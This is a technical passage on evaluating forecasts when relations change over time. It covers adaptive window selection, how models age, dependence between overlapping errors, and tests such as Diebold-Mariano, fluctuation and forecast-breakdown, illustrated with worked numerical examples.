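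Recent data should not always get the most weight. Suppose the mean was 0.5 below its current level for 30 observations, then 1.5 above it for 30, and has been at its current level for the last 40, with noise of standard deviation 1. The optimal weights per observation in the three periods, oldest first, are in the ratio 91 to 31 to 76. The oldest observations get the most weight because their bias offsets the opposite bias of the middle ones. Few analysts would know the past shifts well enough to calculate these weights.

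### Reporting the best of many windows

Theory rarely determines how long the window should be, so an analyst may try several lengths and report the one that works best. Rossi and Inoue (2012) point out in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that different authors studying exchange rates have used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months. A paper usually reports only one length, and readers can't tell how many others its authors tried.

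Rossi and Inoue simulated series of 200 observations with no effect to detect, and applied three kinds of test that should each give a false positive 5% of the time. When the analyst could choose the most favourable window length between 30 and 170 observations, the false positive rate was 17.5 to 25.3%, depending on the test. With only five window lengths to choose from, it was still about 13 to 15%.

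Their remedy is a test that accounts for the search across window sizes. To compare two models, neither of which is a special case of the other, the analyst calculates the usual test statistic, the average loss differential divided by its standard error, for every window size between 15% and 85% of the sample. The largest absolute value is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 2.754, rather than the usual 1.96. Alternatively, the analyst can average the absolute values over all window sizes and compare the result with 1.739. Other kinds of comparison have their own critical values.

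A single window chosen in advance avoids the false positives but may miss a real difference. In one simulation, an extra input helped to predict the series for only the first 80 of 200 periods. The standard test detected this 93% of the time with a window of 20 observations and 21% of the time with a window of 120. The test based on the largest statistic detected it 94% of the time, but this test can also miss a real difference. In a similar simulation with two models that each had an input the other lacked, it detected one model's temporary advantage only 8% of the time, compared with 33% for the standard test with a window of 20.

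Rossi and Inoue applied their tests to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008 to see whether two economic models could improve on a forecast of no change. With a window of 120 months, a model based on interest rates had significant predictive ability in two of eight countries, and a model based on inflation and output had it in two of nine. With the test based on the largest statistic across window lengths, the counts were six and seven, even though that test corrects for searching over windows. With the test based on the average statistic, they were one and three.

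If the largest statistic is significant, the model had predictive ability at some window length, but to use it, a forecaster at the time would have had to know which one. In these results, predictive ability tended to appear with short windows, which fits with the relations changing over time.

### Choosing a window at each origin

Forecasters can avoid this kind of search by choosing the window afresh at every origin, from the data available then. Inoue, Jin and Rossi, in *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, give the example of someone in 2014 who has to decide whether to forecast inflation from the last 30 years of data or the last ten. Their method assumes that the coefficients of a regression change smoothly. It has three steps:

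1. Choose a long pilot window and fit a regression whose coefficients can change over time in a straight line. Use their values at the end of the data to make a reference forecast.
2. For each shorter candidate window, fit an ordinary regression with constant coefficients and make a forecast.
3. Select the window whose forecast is closest to the reference forecast.

The straight line removes much of the bias a long window would otherwise have, so a candidate window that is too long tends to give a forecast far from the reference. However, the reference forecast also has errors, and a poor window can produce a forecast close to it by chance.

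Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extended the method to regressions that condense many economic series into a few common factors. In these regressions, the choice of window also affects how well the factors are estimated. Djogbenou generated 1,000 datasets for each set-up and measured the root mean squared error relative to that of a model fitted on the full sample.

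When the relations changed abruptly halfway through the data, the new method's relative error was about 0.44 to 0.50, compared with about 0.48 to 0.63 for the original method, which treats the estimated factors as if they were known. When the relations changed gradually, the relative error was about 0.51 to 0.60 for the new method and 0.63 to 0.72 for the original. When nothing changed, the new method brought no gain, with relative errors of 1.00 to 1.04.

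The gains were large because the simulated changes were large. The regression's intercept rose from 1 to 5 and the coefficient on the factor from 1 to 3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With a shift of half a standard deviation, as in the earlier example, even the ideal window would reduce the error by much less than half. Djogbenou's evidence comes entirely from simulations, so it doesn't show how often real economic relations change by this much.

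### Adaptive windows for financial risk

Banks forecast large losses as well as averages. A common measure is *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 5% of days. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on those worst days. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, developed a method called bootstrap-based adaptive window selection (BAWS) for such measures. It looks for the longest window that shows no clear sign of a change. At each date, the procedure is as follows:

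1. List the candidate windows, with small gaps between the short lengths and larger gaps between the long ones, and estimate the risk measure from each.
2. Take one candidate and compare it with every shorter window. Over the days in the shorter window, calculate the average loss of the candidate's estimate minus that of the shorter window's own estimate. This gap can't be negative, because the shorter window's estimate is the one that fits those days best.
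3. Work out how large a gap chance alone could produce. Draw days at random from the shorter window, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and estimate the risk measure again. Calculate how much worse this new estimate fits the original days. Repeat this 500 or 1,000 times and take the 90th percentile as the threshold. If neighbouring days are related, draw blocks of consecutive days instead.
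4. Reject the candidate if its gap exceeds the threshold in any of the comparisons.
5. Forecast with the longest candidate that remains.

If the forecast is of a mean and the loss is squared error, the gap in step 2 is the squared difference between the two windows' averages. In the earlier example, with a shift of 0.5 and ten observations since then, the threshold for comparing the last 100 observations with the last ten is about 0.25. The gap would exceed that only about four times in ten, so this comparison alone would often fail to detect the shift. With 250 observations on each side of the shift, the threshold is about 0.01 and the expected gap is more than 0.06, so BAWS would nearly always reject the longer window.

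With the 90th percentile as the cutoff, a single comparison wrongly signals a change about 10% of the time in large samples. A long window has to pass many such comparisons, so the chance of wrongly rejecting it can be higher. Li and colleagues describe a correction for this but don't use it in their tests, because it would usually be too cautious.

They simulated series of 2,000 days and forecast the 95% value at risk from day 501 onward. The table shows the total expected loss above that of a perfect forecast. SAWS is an earlier adaptive method that sets its thresholds with a fixed formula instead of resampling.

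| How the series changes | BAWS | SAWS | Last 250 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in the mean | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 35.4 |
| Two jumps in the mean | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 72.6 |
| Two jumps in mean and variance | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 59.8 |
| Mean follows a sine wave | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 57.8 |
| Mean follows a random walk | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 26.1 |
| Mean grows with random shocks | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 9.5 |

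BAWS did best when the mean jumped or followed a regular wave, but a fixed window of 250 days did slightly better when the mean followed a random walk. In that case, BAWS's adaptive choice of window raised the variance of the estimates to 0.0077, from 0.0047 with the fixed window, while the average bias was almost the same.

The differences in the table are also small relative to the total loss, most of which is unavoidable. With one jump in the mean, the total was 82.3 for BAWS and 85.1 for the 250-day window, a difference of about 3%. All of the simulated series change, so the simulations don't show how much accuracy BAWS loses when nothing changes.

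Li and colleagues also forecast value at risk and expected shortfall for the S&P 500 from the end of 2006 to October 2025. BAWS had the lowest average loss over the whole period, at 2.264, compared with 2.315 for SAWS, 2.357 for a 250-day window and 2.445 for all the data. However, other methods had lower losses in each of the three periods of stress that they examined separately: SAWS in the 2008 financial crisis (3.185 against 3.251 for BAWS) and the COVID-19 crisis (3.875 against 4.050), and a fixed 750-day window, by a small margin, around the American tariffs of 2025 (2.302 against 2.312). The advantage of BAWS over SAWS therefore came from outside the two big crises, which is a drawback for a bank that most needs accurate risk forecasts during a crisis.

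## What do errors from repeated dates show?

A sensible first step in reading the errors from a rolling evaluation is to plot the loss by origin, with a separate line for each horizon. A break tends to look like a step, and gradual change like a slope. An outlier looks like a spike that disappears once the forecasts no longer cover the unusual event.

The signs of the errors matter as well as their size. Suppose one model's errors in four quarters are 3, 5, 4 and 4, and another's are 3, −5, 4 and −4. Both have an average squared error of 16.5, which splits into bias and spread:

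$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}.$$

The split is 16 + 0.5 for the model whose errors are all positive. Its forecasts are always too low, and adding 4 to each would cut the average squared error to 0.5. The split is 0.25 + 16.25 for the model whose errors have mixed signs, so no constant correction would help much.

It is better to calculate bias separately for different stretches of time, because a model that forecasts 4 units too low for two years and 4 units too high for the next two has an average error of zero. A jump in bias with no change in the spread of the errors suggests that the level of the series has moved. If the spread grows but the bias doesn't, the series has probably become noisier.

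Measuring the loss separately at each horizon can also change the conclusion. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) tested whether Google searches help to forecast COVID-19 statistics up to 14 days ahead. It compared two models on the same dates, one using only past values of the series and the other also using past searches. Searches for "loss of smell" lowered the root mean squared error of forecasts of American cases by about 1% at one day and 18% at 14 days. Searches for "covid vaccine" improved forecasts of vaccinations by about 5% at seven days, but hardly at all at 14 days.

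When a model's error rises, scoring a simple benchmark on the same dates shows whether the period was hard for other methods too. If the model's error rises from 10 to 15 while the error of a no-change forecast rises from 20 to 30, the model's error is still half the benchmark's. If the no-change forecast's error stays at 20, something has probably gone wrong with the model.

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) used this comparison for language models that rank possible drug targets. It scored them by average precision, which depends on how many correct answers a list contains. The lists shrank over the years, so the analysts adjusted the score for list size. The adjusted score still fell by about 0.01 a year in two of the test conditions. However, the fall was not significant relative to a benchmark based on the history of clinical trials, so the analysts did not attribute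 it to the models. The models may still have declined, but the data can't distinguish their decline from a general one.

### Has the model aged, or was the period hard?

A benchmark gives only indirect evidence on whether a model is out of date. A more direct check is to fit the same model at several dates and score every version on every later period. Here are made-up errors for three versions of one model:

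| Fitted on data through | Error in 2022 | Error in 2023 | Error in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 2022 | | 11 | 16 |
| 2023 | | | 15 |

The error of the model fitted through 2021 rises from 10 in 2022 to 18 in 2024. From that row alone, we can't tell whether the model's parameters were out of date or 2024 was harder to forecast. The model fitted through 2023 has an error of 15 in 2024, so refitting removes 3 of the rise and leaves 5. Old parameters can't explain the remaining 5, because each model was fitted through the year before the one compared here, 2022 for the first and 2024 for the second.

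Each column compares models of different ages on the same targets. The diagonal (10, 11, 15) compares equally fresh models on different targets. Along a row, both the model's age and the target change. Someone who deploys a model once and monitors its error sees only one row.

If the training window expands, part of the 3 may come from having more data instead of newer data. The 5 may reflect a noisier year, or a new influence on the series that the model leaves out, which refitting would not fix. A no-change forecast is a useful comparison because it has no parameters to go out of date. If its error also rose by half between 2022 and 2024, then 2024 was probably just harder to forecast.

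A model's age is the test date minus the fitting date, so any two of the three determine the third. Suppose that models get steadily worse with age, that later fits are steadily better and that later years are steadily harder to forecast. Even with more data, an analyst can't separate these three trends without assuming something about one of them.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues built tables of this kind for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021). They kept the test period fixed and varied the training period, because differences in difficulty between test sets would otherwise have distorted the comparison. They also kept the amount of training data about the same. One of their eight tasks was to identify a politician's party from a tweet. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 out of 100 on other tweets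 from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020, while a model trained on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0 on tweets from that year. Training on newer tweets therefore recovered 29.6 of the 43 points lost, leaving a gap of 13.4.

Scores fell much faster over time on some tasks than on others. On average, each extra period between training and testing lowered scores by 7.72 points for predicting party affiliation but only 0.26 points for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. These numbers are weak evidence about current models, but newer studies still use the same kind of table.

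### How fast do models age?

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained a small language model on news articles from January 2012 and compared it with a copy they updated every month. In later months, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 30% higher than the updated copy's. They tested both models on the same articles, so the gap can't be explained by some months being harder to predict.

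In medicine, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that predict whether a psychiatric patient will attempt suicide within a year. They used records from a large hospital group in Boston and fitted models for each year from 2010 to 2020. They measured ageing by comparing an old model with a "newborn" one, trained on other patients from the test year itself:

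$$\text{ageing} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{old}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - 0.5}.$$

The denominator is the amount by which the new model's AUC exceeds 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. If the new model's AUC is 0.80 and the old model's is 0.77, the loss is 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%.

A regression fitted on all past years lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight, while one fitted on a single year's patients lost more than 17% after eight. Xiong and colleagues' method, ADAPT, searches for a model that would still work under the worst plausible mixture of past and present conditions. It lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight.

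These figures probably overstate what a hospital could gain by retraining. As in the graduation example, outcomes become known late, and the newborn model is trained on some that a hospital would not yet know when it needed the predictions.

A single row of the hospital data can also mislead. In 2020, regressions fitted on all data up to various earlier years had an average AUC of 0.846, while newly fitted versions of the same regression, each tested in its own year, averaged 0.800. A hospital that monitored one of the older models might have concluded that it was improving with age, when 2020 was an easier year to predict. In the column for 2020, the older regression was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.824 for the one fitted on data up to 2015 and 0.888 for the one fitted on data up to 2019.

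### When slow ageing is not a virtue

A model's accuracy may fall little over time because it was low from the start. In the hospital study, maximin, a very cautious method, lost only 5.2% of its accuracy after eight years, less than ADAPT. But maximin's average AUC when new was 0.730, compared with 0.815 for ADAPT.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained to predict a student's sex from a portrait. The data were 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, in 104 yearly sets. For each year, they trained 21 kinds of neural network on all the portraits up to that year, then tested every version on every year. A large convolutional network, which is designed to pick out local details, had an average accuracy of about 93% on the last year of its training period and 79% on later years. A small network with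 no built-in information about image layout fell from about 69% to 62%.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust after deployment. These two networks fit that pattern in percentage points, as the large convolutional network lost 13.7 and the small one 7.1. But the large network was still the most accurate of all 21 on later years, so on average it remained the best choice. The order reverses if we measure ageing as Xiong and colleagues do, by the share of its lead over guessing that a model loses. The large network lost 32% and the small one 37%.

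The average loss also hides how much the result depends on the last year of training data. All the networks trained up to 1944 did worse on later portraits than on those from 1944, but 18 of the 21 networks trained up to 1978 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. The large convolutional network, for example, had an accuracy of 86% for 1978 and 91% for later years. Accuracy rose because the portraits from 1978 were harder to classify than later ones.

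Another problem is that averaging a triangular table's scores for later years gives much more weight to networks trained on few portraits. In a full table of 104 years, the networks trained only on the first year supply 103 of these scores, while those trained up to the second-to-last year supply one. Each supplies one score to the diagonal. Networks trained only on 1905 did no better than guessing on later years, and most did little better on 1905 itself. Some of the measured decay therefore comes from a shortage of early data.

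Holzinger and Colletti also plot accuracy against the number of years since training, averaged over all training dates. The right-hand end of this curve has the same problem, since only networks trained in the first few years can be tested 100 years later. An analyst can avoid it by comparing ages only on training and test dates for which every age is available.

Measured accuracy also depends on how far ahead a model is tested. Madaan and colleagues used the same collection of portraits from 1930 onward, but tested each yearly update of a small convolutional network only on the following ten years. Accuracy averaged 92.6%, compared with 79% for the best network in the other study, which was tested on all later years. In the worst of the ten years, accuracy averaged 86.9%.

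Madaan and colleagues tried to predict a model's next parameters from its past ones, which might be possible if models age in a regular way. Across two news tasks and four other datasets, no method consistently did better than the most recent model. On the portraits, extending the latest change in the parameters lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.8%, and averaging all past parameters lowered it to 87.3%. For the news summaries, they also used hindsight to calculate how far to extend each change. The best step was often small and sometimes in the opposite direction.

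### Why overlapping errors count for less

Patterns in errors look more convincing than they are when the errors depend on one another. This happens with most forecasts for several periods ahead, because forecasts from neighbouring origins cover some of the same periods.

A random walk, in which each month adds an independent shock $u$ with variance $s^2$, shows how much this matters. The error of a no-change forecast for three months ahead is the sum of the three shocks that follow:

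$$e_t = u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + u_{t+3}.$$

A forecast made one month later has the error $u_{t+2} + u_{t+3} + u_{t+4}$. The two errors share two of their three shocks, so their correlation is 2/3. For forecasts made two months apart it is 1/3, and for those made three or more months apart it is zero. With $N$ monthly origins, the variance of the average error is approximately

$$\frac{3s^2}{N}\left(1 + 2\cdot\frac{2}{3} + 2\cdot\frac{1}{3}\right) = 3\cdot\frac{3s^2}{N}.$$

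This is three times the variance for independent errors. The 58 monthly origins in the earlier example therefore give an estimate of the average bias at three months that is about as precise as one from 19 independent errors. The design with a step of three months had 20 origins, and its three-month errors share no shocks, so the 38 extra origins in the monthly design add essentially nothing to the precision of this estimate.

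The extra origins are more useful for measuring the average *squared* error. If the shocks are normally distributed, the correlations between squared errors are 4/9 and 1/9, so the 58 errors are about as informative as 27 independent ones.

For a random walk, the errors from $N$ forecasts, made every period for $h$ periods ahead, count as about $N/h$ independent errors when estimating bias, so a short test provides few of them. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) evaluates economic forecasts over about 13 to 17 quarters since the pandemic. If those series behaved like random walks, 17 quarterly forecasts for a year ahead would count as only four or five independent errors.

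Forecasts at different horizons can also overlap. In the model of *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022), two errors are independent if the periods from forecast date to target date don't overlap, and are usually dependent otherwise. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) points out that errors at different horizons from the same origin are dependent. For a random walk, the one-month and three-month errors from one origin have a correlation of 0.58. The 60 forecasts from 20 origins therefore contain less information than 60 independent ones.

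The random walk is an extreme case because every shock is permanent. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), 61 weather forecasts started six days apart, so neighbouring 35-day forecasts shared 29 days. A random walk would give a correlation of 0.83, but the measured correlation was 0.08. After a standard correction, the 61 forecasts are equivalent to about 52 independent ones. Measuring the correlation is therefore better than assuming it from the overlap.

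In their study of Google searches, Velichko and Mahmoud used windows of 400 days and moved them by one day at a time, so neighbouring windows share 399 days. Within each window, they trained the models on the first 60% of the origins and tested them on the rest. Searches for "loss of smell" improved the accuracy of forecasts of American cases in 64% of 828 windows. The data cover 1,227 days, which is enough for only three windows with no days in common. Treating all 828 windows as independent would put the share eight standard errors above one half, which would overstate the evidence.

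Velichko and Mahmoud limit their claims accordingly. They use the 64% to describe how persistent the improvement was. They don't treat it as a count of successful replications or use it in a significance test. They chart the range of the middle half of the windows and state that it is not a confidence interval. They also don't link a peak in the results to a particular date or infer that searches cause cases. Making a stronger claim would require a test that allows for the dependence.

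### How far back should the average go?

Even when the errors are independent, the analyst has to decide how many to average. In the first example, model A's estimated current error is 8 using only the last year and 3.5 using all four years. Averaging fewer years makes the estimate noisier, while averaging more years includes older errors that may be outdated. Choosing a training window involves a similar trade-off, but the choice here affects only the estimate of the model's accuracy, not the model itself.

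Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a way to choose the evaluation window from the losses themselves. It has four steps:

1. For each candidate window of $k$ periods, calculate the average loss $\bar{L}_k$.
2. Calculate a margin of uncertainty $m_k$ for that average. Its main part is $v_k\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n_k}$, where $v_k$ is the standard deviation of the losses, $n_k$ is their number and $\delta$ is a small probability. A second part depends on the range of possible losses and shrinks faster as losses accumulate.
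3. Estimate how far old losses distort the average. Compare it with the average in every shorter window $i$, and subtract both margins from the difference. The estimated bias is the largest result, or zero if none is positive:
$$b_k = \max_{i \le k}\left(|\bar{L}_k - \bar{L}_i| - m_k - m_i,\ 0\right).$$
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of margin and estimated bias.

Suppose that a model makes 50 forecasts a month. Its average loss was 4 for two years and has been 5 for the last six months, with a standard deviation of 2 throughout. With $\delta = 0.1$ and only the main part of the margin, three candidate windows give:

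| Window | Average loss | Margin | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 5.0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 30 months | 4.2 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The method selects six months and correctly estimates the current loss as 5. However, if every length from one to 30 months is a candidate, it selects 11 months and estimates 4.5. Step 3 ignores any difference smaller than the two margins combined, so the average can include several months of old losses. The method is therefore slow to detect a moderate rise in error.

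Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate is as good as one from the window that best balances bias and noise, up to a constant and a factor that grows slowly with the number of periods. If the last change happened 20 periods ago, for example, the method does about as well as an analyst who knew that date. The proof requires the losses to be independent and have a known range, so it doesn't cover overlapping forecasts. The experiments use a $\delta$ of 0.1, which is less strict than the proof requires, and drop the second part of the margin.

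An analyst can use the same method to compare two models by applying it to the difference between their losses. If a hard period raises both losses equally, the difference doesn't change, so a long window remains usable. To choose among more than two models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament of these comparisons.

The tournament was tested on two real datasets. In one, the models estimated the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that were about deep learning, and this share drifted slowly over 200 weeks. In the other, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months, with more abrupt changes. The table compares the adaptive window with fixed evaluation windows, whose lengths are in weeks for the preprints and months for the apartments. Lower values are better.

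| Evaluation window | Preprints: excess squared error (× 1,000) | Apartments: squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The fixed window that worked best for the preprints was among the worst for the apartments. The adaptive window avoided the large errors, though it was not the best for either dataset. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both datasets, but nobody could have known that in advance.

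The method doesn't use regular patterns such as seasons. A retailer predicting the size of this December's forecast error may learn more from the last few Decembers than from October and November. But every candidate window runs back from the present without gaps, so it can't include past Decembers without the months in between.

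## How can one test whether accuracy has changed?

Even if a model's true accuracy never changes, chance will produce some runs of bad forecasts. A formal test starts from a *null hypothesis*, such as "these two models are equally accurate", and measures how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. At the 5% level, the analyst accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true.

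### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test for comparing two models, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995, uses the loss differential $d_t$, the loss of model A minus the loss of model B on the same target. With $n$ differentials and an average of $\bar{d}$, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{d}}{\hat{\omega}}.$$

Here $\hat{\omega}$ estimates the standard deviation of the differentials and allows for correlation between neighbouring ones, which overlapping forecasts usually cause. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero. In a large sample, the analyst rejects it at the 5% level if $DM$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For example, 100 independent differentials with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2 give a statistic of 2.5, so B is significantly more accurate.

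Because the statistic depends on the average loss difference, periods when A is better can cancel periods when B is better. Suppose A's expected loss is 1 higher than B's for 50 periods and 1 lower for the next 50, and the loss difference has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The models differ in expected loss at every date, but the expected average difference is zero. The test would reject equal accuracy less than 1% of the time, which is less often than for two equally good models, because the switch inflates the estimated noise.

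### Inflation forecasts that look unbiased

The same cancellation can hide faults in a single forecaster's record. Rossi examined forecasts of American inflation two quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey that began in 1968. The test was a regression of the forecast error on the forecast itself:

$$e_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{y}_{t+h|t} + u_{t+h}.$$

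If a forecaster uses all the available information well, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be zero. A non-zero $\alpha$ means a constant bias, and a non-zero $\beta$ means that the error tends to change with the level of the forecast. Over the whole sample, the p-values were 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the SPF. If both coefficients were zero, chance would produce results at least this extreme about 80% of the time.

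However, both sets of forecasts were generally too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1990s. Rossi ran the same regression in rolling windows and compared the largest statistic with a critical value that accounts for searching across windows. This test rejected the null hypothesis for both forecasters.

This is good evidence that the forecasts were biased for long stretches, but weaker evidence that the forecasters were careless. Rossi notes that unpredictable oil-price shocks hit the economy repeatedly in the 1970s. A run of such shocks can push many errors in the same direction even if each forecast was sensible at the time.

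### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, published in 2010, applies this rolling approach to two competing models. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero at every date, not just on average. The test has three steps:

1. Choose an evaluation window of $m$ consecutive forecasts, such as 30% of the total.
2. Move the window through the sample one forecast at a time. At each position, calculate
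$$F_t = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,\bar{d}_{t,m}}{\hat{\omega}},$$
where $\bar{d}_{t,m}$ is the average differential in the window centred on date $t$.
3. Take the largest absolute value of $F_t$ and compare it with the critical value for that window length.

*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) reports that the original test's critical value at the 5% level is 3.012 for a window of 30% of the sample. This exceeds the 1.96 used for a single window because the analyst picks the most extreme of many results. With three separate windows, the chance that at least one result exceeds 1.96 would be 14%, so the threshold would have to be 2.39 to keep that chance at 5%. A rolling window also takes all the positions in between, which makes an extreme result more likely to occur by chance and raises the threshold further.

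In the example with a switch after 50 periods, the standard deviation of all 100 differentials is about 1.41, because the switch adds to their variation. A window of 30 that lies entirely in the first half has an expected statistic of about $\sqrt{30} \times 1/1.41 = 3.9$, and one entirely in the second half has about −3.9. The fluctuation test would therefore usually reject, whereas the Diebold-Mariano test almost never would.

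According to uncovered interest parity, the difference between two countries' interest rates should predict how their exchange rate will move. Rossi compared forecasts based on this theory with a no-change forecast, using monthly data on the British pound and the US dollar. The theory's forecasts had a slightly higher mean squared error (0.0249 versus 0.0245), and tests of average accuracy found no significant difference. But the fluctuation test showed that they were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast in the mid-1980s and not afterwards.

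A trader could not simply have exploited this result, because each value of $F_t$ describes a window centred on date $t$, and calculating it for 1985 requires forecast errors from later years. The window also makes it hard to date an advantage, since one that lasts two years can raise the statistic for much longer. Current users most want to know which model is better at the end of the sample, but the last centred window covers all of the last $m$ forecasts.

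The results also depend on the benchmark. Rossi used yearly data to test whether economic variables predict the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. Some variables predicted it better than a random walk for a time, including the gap in yields between riskier and safer corporate bonds, which helped mainly in the 1950s. But none predicted it better than the historical average return.

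The fluctuation test can reject even when relative accuracy has not changed. Its null hypothesis is that A and B are equally accurate at every date, so it will also tend to reject if A is better by the same amount throughout. The analyst therefore has to look at the path of $F_t$. A statistic that is always strongly negative suggests that A is consistently better, while one that moves from well below zero to well above it suggests that A was better at first and B later.

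### The one-time reversal test

The fluctuation test suits advantages that come and go gradually. For a single large switch, Giacomini and Rossi proposed the one-time reversal test, which has the same null hypothesis but tries every possible date for the switch. The steps are:

1. Take a candidate date $t$, leaving out the first and last 15% of the sample so that both sides contain enough forecasts.
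2. Fit the regression $d_j = \alpha + \delta D_j + u_j$, where $D_j$ is 1 for forecasts up to date $t$ and 0 afterwards. The average differential is then $\alpha + \delta$ before the switch and $\alpha$ after it.
3. Test whether $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both zero.
4. Repeat for every candidate date and keep the largest statistic. Its date is the estimated date of the switch.

If the differentials are independent, the statistic for one date is

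$$W_t = \frac{n_1\bar{d}_1^2 + n_2\bar{d}_2^2}{s^2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of forecasts before and after the date, $\bar{d}_1$ and $\bar{d}_2$ are their average differentials, and $s^2$ is the variance around those averages. Squaring the two averages prevents them from cancelling. In the earlier example, the expected averages are 1 and −1, so $W_t$ is about $(50+50)/1 = 100$ at the true date.

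If the date were chosen in advance, the 5% critical value in a large sample would be 5.99. Searching over dates requires a higher value, for the same reason as in the fluctuation test. The test can also reject when one model has a constant advantage, because $\alpha$ is then non-zero. To test only for a change, an analyst can test whether $\delta$ alone is zero, again with a critical value that allows for the search.

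### The forecast breakdown test

Comparing two models cannot reveal a decline that they share. For a single model, Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, use the model's own fit to past data as the standard. The test, published in final form in 2009, works as follows:

1. At each forecast origin, fit the model and calculate its average loss on the data used for fitting.
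2. When the outcome arrives, subtract that average from the loss of the forecast. The difference is the *surprise loss*:
$$SL_{t+h} = L_{t+h} - \bar{L}_t.$$
3. Average the $n$ surprise losses and divide by the standard error:
$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\overline{SL}}{\hat{\sigma}}.$$
4. Reject at the 5% level if $t$ exceeds 1.645.

The null hypothesis is that the expected average surprise loss is zero. The critical value is below 1.96 because the test is one-sided, counting only larger-than-expected losses as a breakdown. The critical value needs no adjustment for a search because there is only one average. A two-sided test makes sense when smaller-than-expected losses also matter, as they would to an investor who would have taken more risk had they known the forecasts would be so accurate.

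The standard error takes more care than in the Diebold-Mariano test because the same observation may appear in the in-sample average at many origins and also supply an out-of-sample loss. Giacomini and Rossi rewrite the average surprise loss as a weighted average of all the losses and estimate its variance. The weights depend on whether the training window is fixed, moving or expanding. If the analyst fits and evaluates the model with different loss functions, the variance must also allow for errors in the fitted parameters.

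Overfitting raises the surprise loss even if nothing changes. With $k$ fitted coefficients, $m$ training observations and noise of variance $s^2$, a correctly specified regression has an expected squared error of about $s^2(1-k/m)$ on the training data and $s^2(1+k/m)$ on new data. For five coefficients and 60 months, these are 0.92 and 1.08 times the noise variance. The gap shrinks as the training window grows, but in short samples it can be mistaken for a breakdown. Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction for it.

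They applied the test to the Phillips curve, which forecasts inflation from unemployment, and found some evidence of a breakdown in the United States. They also related the surprise losses to economic conditions to see whether breakdowns could be predicted. Inflation volatility and changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates both played a key role.

Noisier data can make forecasts less accurate even when the model's parameters are still right, so an analyst should check whether a freshly fitted model or a simple benchmark also did worse.

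### When one extreme episode dominates

All of these tests rely on averages over many forecasts, and a few extreme errors can dominate those averages. Iacone and colleagues show this with a comparison that should be easy, between the SPF's estimates of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP and a benchmark of zero growth. The benchmark is poor because real output and prices usually both rise.

| Period | SPF error | Benchmark error | Diebold-Mariano | Most extreme fluctuation statistic |
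|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 | −5.83 |
| 2000 to third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 | −2.49 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, and a negative statistic means the SPF was more accurate. The critical values are 2.032 for the Diebold-Mariano test, slightly above 1.96 because of the small sample, and 3.012 for the fluctuation test. On data up to 2019, both tests clearly reject equal accuracy. Adding three quarters of data from the Covid-19 crisis increases the SPF's relative advantage, but neither test then rejects equal accuracy.

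The reason is that an extreme differential raises the estimated noise as well as the average. Suppose that one of $n$ differentials has a huge value $D$ and the rest are negligible. The average is $D/n$ and the standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{n}$, so

$$DM \approx \frac{\sqrt{n} \times D/n}{D/\sqrt{n}} = 1.$$

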